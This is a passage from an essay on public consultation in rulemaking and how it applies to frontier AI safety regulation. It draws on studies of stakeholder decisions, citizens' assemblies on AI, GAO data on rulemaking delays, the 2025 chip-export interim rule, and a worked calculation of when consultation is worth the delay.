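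That is encouraging if the evidence was accurate and complete, but it also shows how much power people have when they choose the evidence. If a few facts can move opinion by 39 points, leaving out a few might do the same. Anyone who suspects that a briefing on immigration was biased can check it against public statistics, but the most important facts about frontier AI may be in a developer's private logs.

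### Do decisions get better?

Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, tried to measure whether participation improves decisions, which is a separate question from whether it changes people's minds. His team screened more than 1,800 published case studies of Americans taking part in environmental decisions and kept the 239 that had enough detail. They scored each on the quality of the outcome, for example whether participants had added information or found a cheaper solution. They also scored participants' technical resources, meaning their own training and their access to experts.

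| Type of process | High-quality outcome | Good technical resources |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 53% of 30 cases | 39% of 23 cases |
| Advisory committees that didn't seek consensus | 63% of 41 | 66% of 35 |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 69% of 54 | 85% of 53 |
| Negotiation or mediation | 81% of 47 | 92% of 37 |

Public meetings, the process most like open comment, did worst on both measures. Beierle describes meetings about the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, where the EPA tightly controlled the agenda and residents came away feeling "ignorant and overwhelmed". The meetings contributed little to the clean-up plan. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a citizens' committee worked for two years with its own consultants, and the Department of Energy credited it with a plan that saved over $2 billion.

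These results don't show that panels chosen by lot do better than open comment. Most of the advisory committees consisted of people who represented an interest group or a point of view. Of the cases with data on participants' expertise, only about 15% involved people with little obvious expertise. More than 80% of the cases concerned a single place, such as a landfill or a park, and only about 5% involved writing a regulation or standard. Beierle also had no comparable decisions made without participation, so he couldn't say what would have happened if the agencies had acted alone.

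The scoring may also favour processes that end in agreement. One common measure of quality was whether some participants gained without any others losing. People rarely sign an agreement that makes them worse off, so a successful negotiation will almost always pass that test. But a deal that suits every participant can still harm people who weren't involved, and the future victims of an AI catastrophe can't take part. The figures on technical resources don't have this problem, and the gap between meetings and consensus committees is even larger on that measure.

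Beierle found only a weak link between the two measures. In some cases, well-trained participants made little difference because the agency had given them no real part in the decision. Expert briefings may therefore achieve little if no one has to consider the panel's conclusions.

The US National Research Council published a broader review in 2008, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern. Its main conclusion was that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions "when done well", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. The review also warned that participation "has done more harm than good" when agencies do it badly, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008).

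The review's description of good practice matters because "when done well" would be circular if it only meant "when it works". According to the National Academies' chapter *Practice*, success is more likely if the process includes everyone with an interest in the decision and lets them help define the problem. The agency also has to be committed to using the results. The review warned that some agencies had used participation to divert people from dissent into safer activities.

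The Federation of American Scientists also quotes the review as calling the power to define the questions "critical". For example, if the Korean commission had asked its panel only about the two reactors, Moon could have learned that most members wanted to finish them without learning that most also wanted less nuclear power.

### Panels on AI

Several groups have held panels or similar events on AI since 2025, but on much broader subjects than a rule against catastrophes.

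| Event | Who took part | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 citizens | 20 proposals |
| "AI Risk Inquiry", early 2026 | A group convened by campaigners | Recommendations by consensus |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, spring 2026 | 99 participants | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

The Swiss assembly is the closest to the panels described above. A research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), combines the members' proposals with a survey of 734 residents. The organisers started by asking what role people want AI to play in society, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Members have to divide their time among many subjects when the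 question is that broad, so a regulator is unlikely to learn from them how often a developer should test whether its models can help someone make biological weapons.

The AI Risk Inquiry did focus on risk. Its members studied and discussed the dangers of AI for five weeks before agreeing on recommendations, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026). The first recommendation asks for laws to stop data centres from taking water and energy that people and ecosystems need. That is a real concern, but not the kind of sudden disaster that New York's law covers. A campaign group, Project Save the World, ran the inquiry, so a government would want to know how the group chose the members before treating their conclusions as the public's.

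The Edinburgh event lasted a day and brought together stakeholders, not a random sample of citizens. One of its recommendations, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, was that governments should hold a citizens' assembly on AI. The others covered subjects such as AI skills, national infrastructure and health data.

Universities and campaigners organised these events, so no government had to act on the results or explain why it hadn't. In Cambridge and South Korea, the authorities had stopped the disputed work and were waiting for an answer. That probably gave those panels more influence than the quality of their discussions did. A government could still adopt some of the Swiss proposals, but it can also ignore them without consequence.

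A panel on frontier AI would need a question that its members could answer. As Xiyue (2026) points out in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, believing in deliberation doesn't tell us which decisions about AI an assembly should make. Forty citizens can't measure the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but they could say what chance would be too high for a company to impose on everyone else, or whether developers should have to tell the public about near misses. They wouldn't need to be engineers to answer these questions, because they would be answering as people who would have to live with the risk.

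According to the Living Library's summary, a report by the charity Connected by Data sets out five models for citizens' assemblies on AI, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. If they reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, no single company or campaign group would control the briefing, because many experts contribute to the report. But those experts depend partly on what developers choose to disclose, so the panel would also need someone with access to the developers' records to tell it what the report had missed.

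## When is consultation worth the delay?

Cambridge and South Korea stopped the disputed work while their panels deliberated. But when an agency consults the public about a new safeguard, the dangerous activity usually continues, so each month of consultation delays protection by a month. The delay is worthwhile only if the agency is likely enough to learn something that improves its decision.

### How long rules take

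The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 significant rules from the start of work to publication. They took just over four years on average, ranging from less than a year to nearly 14 (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2009). The table shows each agency's average, calculated from GAO's figures.

| Agency (four rules each) | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule |
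|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A 60-day comment period would take up only about 4% of the average rulemaking time. Reading and answering the comments takes longer, but GAO couldn't say how much longer because the agencies had little data on how their staff spent their time. The 1.6 years after the proposal also include internal and White House reviews, so public comment accounts for only part of that time.

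The comment procedure can also slow drafting, because the "logical outgrowth" test encourages agencies to do most of the work before they propose anything. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, blames judges for most of this early delay. But the SEC also had to satisfy the courts, and it drafted its four proposals in about eight months each, so the difficulty of the subject and the priorities of an agency's managers must matter too.

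### Has procedure slowed rulemaking to a crawl?

Many legal scholars think rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies take years to write a rule or give up trying.

Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the claim that procedure is the main cause of delay in rulemaking and largely rejected it. Cary Coglianese, who reviewed their study for Jotwell, reports that it covered 14,495 rules and that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that needed White House review usually finished sooner than similar rules that didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken more than about 21 months.

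Agencies may work harder on the rules they send to the White House, so this result doesn't show that adding a review speeds up a rule. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra step causes a long delay.

Rulemaking at the Interior Department slowed after 1975. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, followed 2,718 rules that the department issued between 1950 and 1990. The share of rules finished within a year of being proposed fell from about 90% up to 1975 to about 65% afterward.

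In return, the public got answers to its comments. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because of these answers. In a typical rule from 1959, officials said only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule about signs and structures in a park near the White House included nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments.

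Pierce objects that the Interior study measured time only from the proposal and so missed most of the delay. He also points out that supporters of the ossification thesis mainly worry about the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, not the thousands of routine ones. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that fits his argument. Economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, and more than four if the agency began with an advance notice.

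Both sides may be right about different rules. A binding rule on frontier AI would probably resemble Pierce's cases, because it would be technical and companies might sue. But agencies can finish even a difficult rule quickly if an administration wants it. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts 61 major rules on banking and health care that agencies finished within about two years of the laws behind them. The Volcker rule, which came from one of the same laws, took more than three years. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), a study of more than 11,000 rules, found that agencies hurry when the political climate suits them and otherwise wait for it to improve.

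State agencies may be able to act faster. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and concluded that states issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. The leaders were describing their own agencies and may have described them too favorably, but the finding suggests New York's DIGIT could take comments without spending years on each rule.

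### Rules and AI's pace

Suppose the length of task that an AI model can complete doubles every four months. Over an 18-month rulemaking, it would double 4.5 times, which is about a 23-fold increase. Officials who began by studying models that could do a one-hour task would finish when models could do a 23-hour one. If the doubling time were seven months instead, the increase would be about sixfold, which is still a large change during one rulemaking.

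Cutting out a 60-day comment period would shorten the rulemaking to 16 months, but the models would still improve 16-fold (four doublings) in that time. An agency that wants to keep up therefore has to shorten the drafting or write rules that don't depend on what models can do today. For example, a duty to report break-ins would still make sense when it takes effect, but a rule that names a particular test could be out of date by then.

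The risk that a model will help cause a catastrophe doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. A model that can work for 23 hours might be no more dangerous than one that can work for one hour, or it might have gained the one ability that an attacker lacked.

### How often agencies skip comment

Agencies already avoid some of the delay. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) estimates that from 2003 to 2010 they published about 35% of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) without proposing them first. For other rules the share was about 44%, but many of those were routine, such as new operating hours for drawbridges.

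GAO examined 92 major rules for which an agency had claimed "good cause" to skip comment. Agencies cited an emergency for only 19 of them. They cited a legal deadline for 36, and for 31 they said that a statute had already dictated the content. The EPA issued 30 major rules in those years and proposed all of them first.

Skipping public comment doesn't guarantee speed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010, the Interior Department used the exception to issue new drilling safety rules without comment, but didn't publish them until October 14, nearly six months later. The mine-shelter rule went through a comment period and took only three weeks longer to get from proposal to final text, though that doesn't include the time officials spent drafting the proposal.

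Agencies often ask for comments after issuing a rule this way. They did so for 77 of the 123 major rules that GAO studied in detail. By mid-2012 they had followed up on 51 and changed the text of 31, mostly in response to comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security dropped two requirements from a rule on screening air cargo, nearly two years after issuing it.

For the other 26 rules, the agencies had published neither a follow-up nor a reply to the comments. One of these rules, which defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance, had drawn 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that those comments had informed later guidance. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to reply to comments. The office saw little need to do so, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

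### The chip-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had proposed the reporting rule for developers four months earlier, issued the "AI Diffusion" rule as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of government. The rule required licences to export advanced chips to most countries and put new controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS didn't need to claim an emergency, because export-control law exempts such rules from the APA's comment requirement.

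The rule took effect immediately, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until May 15. That was also the deadline for comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). BIS gave the public about four months to comment on a rule it had already issued, compared with 30 days for the proposed reporting rule. But the timetable left no time to correct a mistake before companies had to comply.

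They never had to, because BIS announced on May 13, with two days left for public comment, that it would rescind the rule. It also told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. BIS (2025) had logged 67 comments by May 16, but they probably didn't determine the decision to rescind. Chip and AI executives and European officials had objected before the rule came out, and a new president had taken office since.

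BIS could have proposed the rule in January, taken comments for 60 days and still had two months to finish it by May 15. But the outgoing administration would have left office by then, which is presumably why it skipped the proposal stage. The chip rule got further than the reporting rule, but it didn't last either. The four-month wait also gave buyers time to import chips before the licence requirement began, which acting without warning usually prevents.

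### Wider exceptions since 2025

Several directives in 2025 encouraged agencies to skip public comment more often. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts such functions from its public comment requirements, so an agency could cite his declaration to restrict foreign access to AI models without consulting the public, though a court might not accept that justification.

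The Department of Health and Human Services also ended its 1971 policy of voluntarily taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The Interior Department adopted a similar policy for public lands in 1958, which helps explain why its use of comment periods grew.

In April, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that are unlawful on their face, without public comment where the good-cause exception allows. He argued in a memorandum that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. In October, the White House office that reviews regulations repeated the advice and shortened the deadlines for its reviews of deregulation.

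These instructions could make a safeguard easier to remove than to create. An agency might spend two years consulting on a rule for AI developers, and its next leaders could then declare the rule unlawful and repeal it in weeks. Even if they were wrong about the law, someone would have to sue to prove it. Judges also disagree about good cause, and GAO notes that two federal appeals courts reached different conclusions about its use in 2010.

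### The delay calculation

The earlier example can show when it is worth waiting. The safeguard there was worth $0.525 billion a year on average without further evidence, and the 10-to-1 test result added $0.75 billion a year.

Suppose the safeguard would last until the end of year five, when models will have changed too much for it to work. If the agency adopts it today, it can expect 5 × $0.525 billion, or $2.625 billion. If it consults for six months first, the safeguard has only 4.5 years left. Let *p* be the chance that the consultation brings out the test result. The expected value is then:

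4.5 × ($0.525 billion + *p* × $0.75 billion)

This equals $2.625 billion when *p* is about 7.8%, so the consultation is worth the delay if its chance of producing the result is higher than that. This chance should exclude cases where the developer would have sent the result to the agency anyway.

An accident may be more likely during the wait, for example because a developer is about to release a much more capable model. The right-hand column shows the case where the chance of an accident is twice as high until the consultation ends and then returns to normal.

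| Length of consultation | Chance needed, normal risk | Chance needed, double risk during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 7% |
| Two months | 2% | 14% |
| Six months | 8% | 45% |
| One year | 18% | Never worthwhile |
| 18 months | 30% | Never worthwhile |

The bar rises so steeply because doubling the risk doubles the safeguard's benefit but not its cost. The net value the agency gives up by waiting therefore rises from $0.525 billion to $3.05 billion a year. If the risk were about 3.5 times as high, six months of consultation wouldn't be worth the delay even if it were certain to produce the result.

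The risk could also be lower during the wait than afterwards. If it were at least 21% lower in those six months, the safeguard wouldn't yet be worth its cost, and the agency would lose nothing by consulting. A gap that large is plausible if models become steadily more dangerous. An agency therefore needs to know when developers plan to release new models as well as how fast the technology is improving on average.

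If the safeguard would be obsolete after two years, the threshold for a six-month consultation would rise from 8% to 23%.

Is 8% realistic? Most members of the public can't run the test, but a university laboratory or a rival developer might already have a result and submit it on learning that the agency is about to act. Comments could also help the agency improve the safeguard. A redesign that cut the risk by 60% instead of 50% would be worth about $0.5 billion a year, and a 12% chance of such an improvement would justify the six-month delay by itself.

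### Act first, take comments afterwards

An interim final rule seems to let an agency act quickly and still take comments. In the example, the agency would keep the $0.26 billion that the safeguard is worth in the first six months and could still drop the safeguard if the test result arrived.

However, an agency may pay less attention to comments once its rule is in force. In GAO's sample, agencies followed up on only 51 of the 77 major rules on which they had asked for comments. Suppose an AI agency had the same chance, about two-thirds, of acting on a test result that arrived after its rule, but would always act on one that arrived before. It should then consult first if the chance of getting the result is above about 23%, and otherwise issue the rule first.

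Acting first also works badly when companies can't recover what they spend. A developer can stop sending monthly reports at little cost, but if it has rebuilt its data centre to meet an interim rule, it can't get the money back when the rule changes. Interim rules are therefore better suited to reporting requirements and temporary limits, and prior comment to rules that require expensive equipment. An agency that issues an interim rule may also have to start again if a court rejects its reason for skipping comment.

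### Expiry dates and scheduled updates

An expiry date forces an agency to review its rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates in many energy regulations, which would lapse unless the agency took comments and extended them. But a rule against catastrophes could lapse because officials were too busy to extend it, and companies could put off complying in the hope that it would.

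Attaching the expiry date to the exception would be safer. An interim rule could lapse after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version. Officials who wanted to keep the safeguard would then have a strong reason to reply. Congress did something similar for air cargo when it ordered an interim rule and set a deadline for the final one.

Scheduled updates suit numbers that go out of date, such as New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. An agency could take comments once on a method for adjusting the number, then apply the method every year. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, updates some rates this way. Because the law prescribes the calculation, there is little to comment on each year. New York's threshold is part of the Act, so the legislature would first have to give DIGIT the power to change it.

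If better training techniques made small models dangerous, an agency could adjust its computing threshold every January and still miss them. It would need to take comments every few years on how it decides which models to regulate, or sooner if an incident involved a model below the threshold.

### Short expert reviews

In the example, a two-week review would be worth the delay if it had at least about a 0.5% chance of producing the decisive test result, or about 3% if the risk doubled during the wait. The chance would probably be much higher than that if reviewers could see developers' confidential results. A short review is therefore almost always worthwhile when the agency has two weeks to spare.

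Expert advice can be slow, though. GAO found that two of the EPA's drinking-water rules drew on an expert panel that had met years before the agency proposed them. Panels, public meetings and analysis for those rules and five related ones cost more than $13 million. To get an answer in two weeks, an agency would have to choose its reviewers, check them for conflicts of interest and arrange their access to secret material before it needed them.

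A small group of reviewers would also leave out people like the hospital security manager who knows how an attack would spread through her network. The agency could hear from her without delaying the rule by keeping a docket open while staff draft it. In GAO's 16 cases, drafting lasted more than two and a half years on average.
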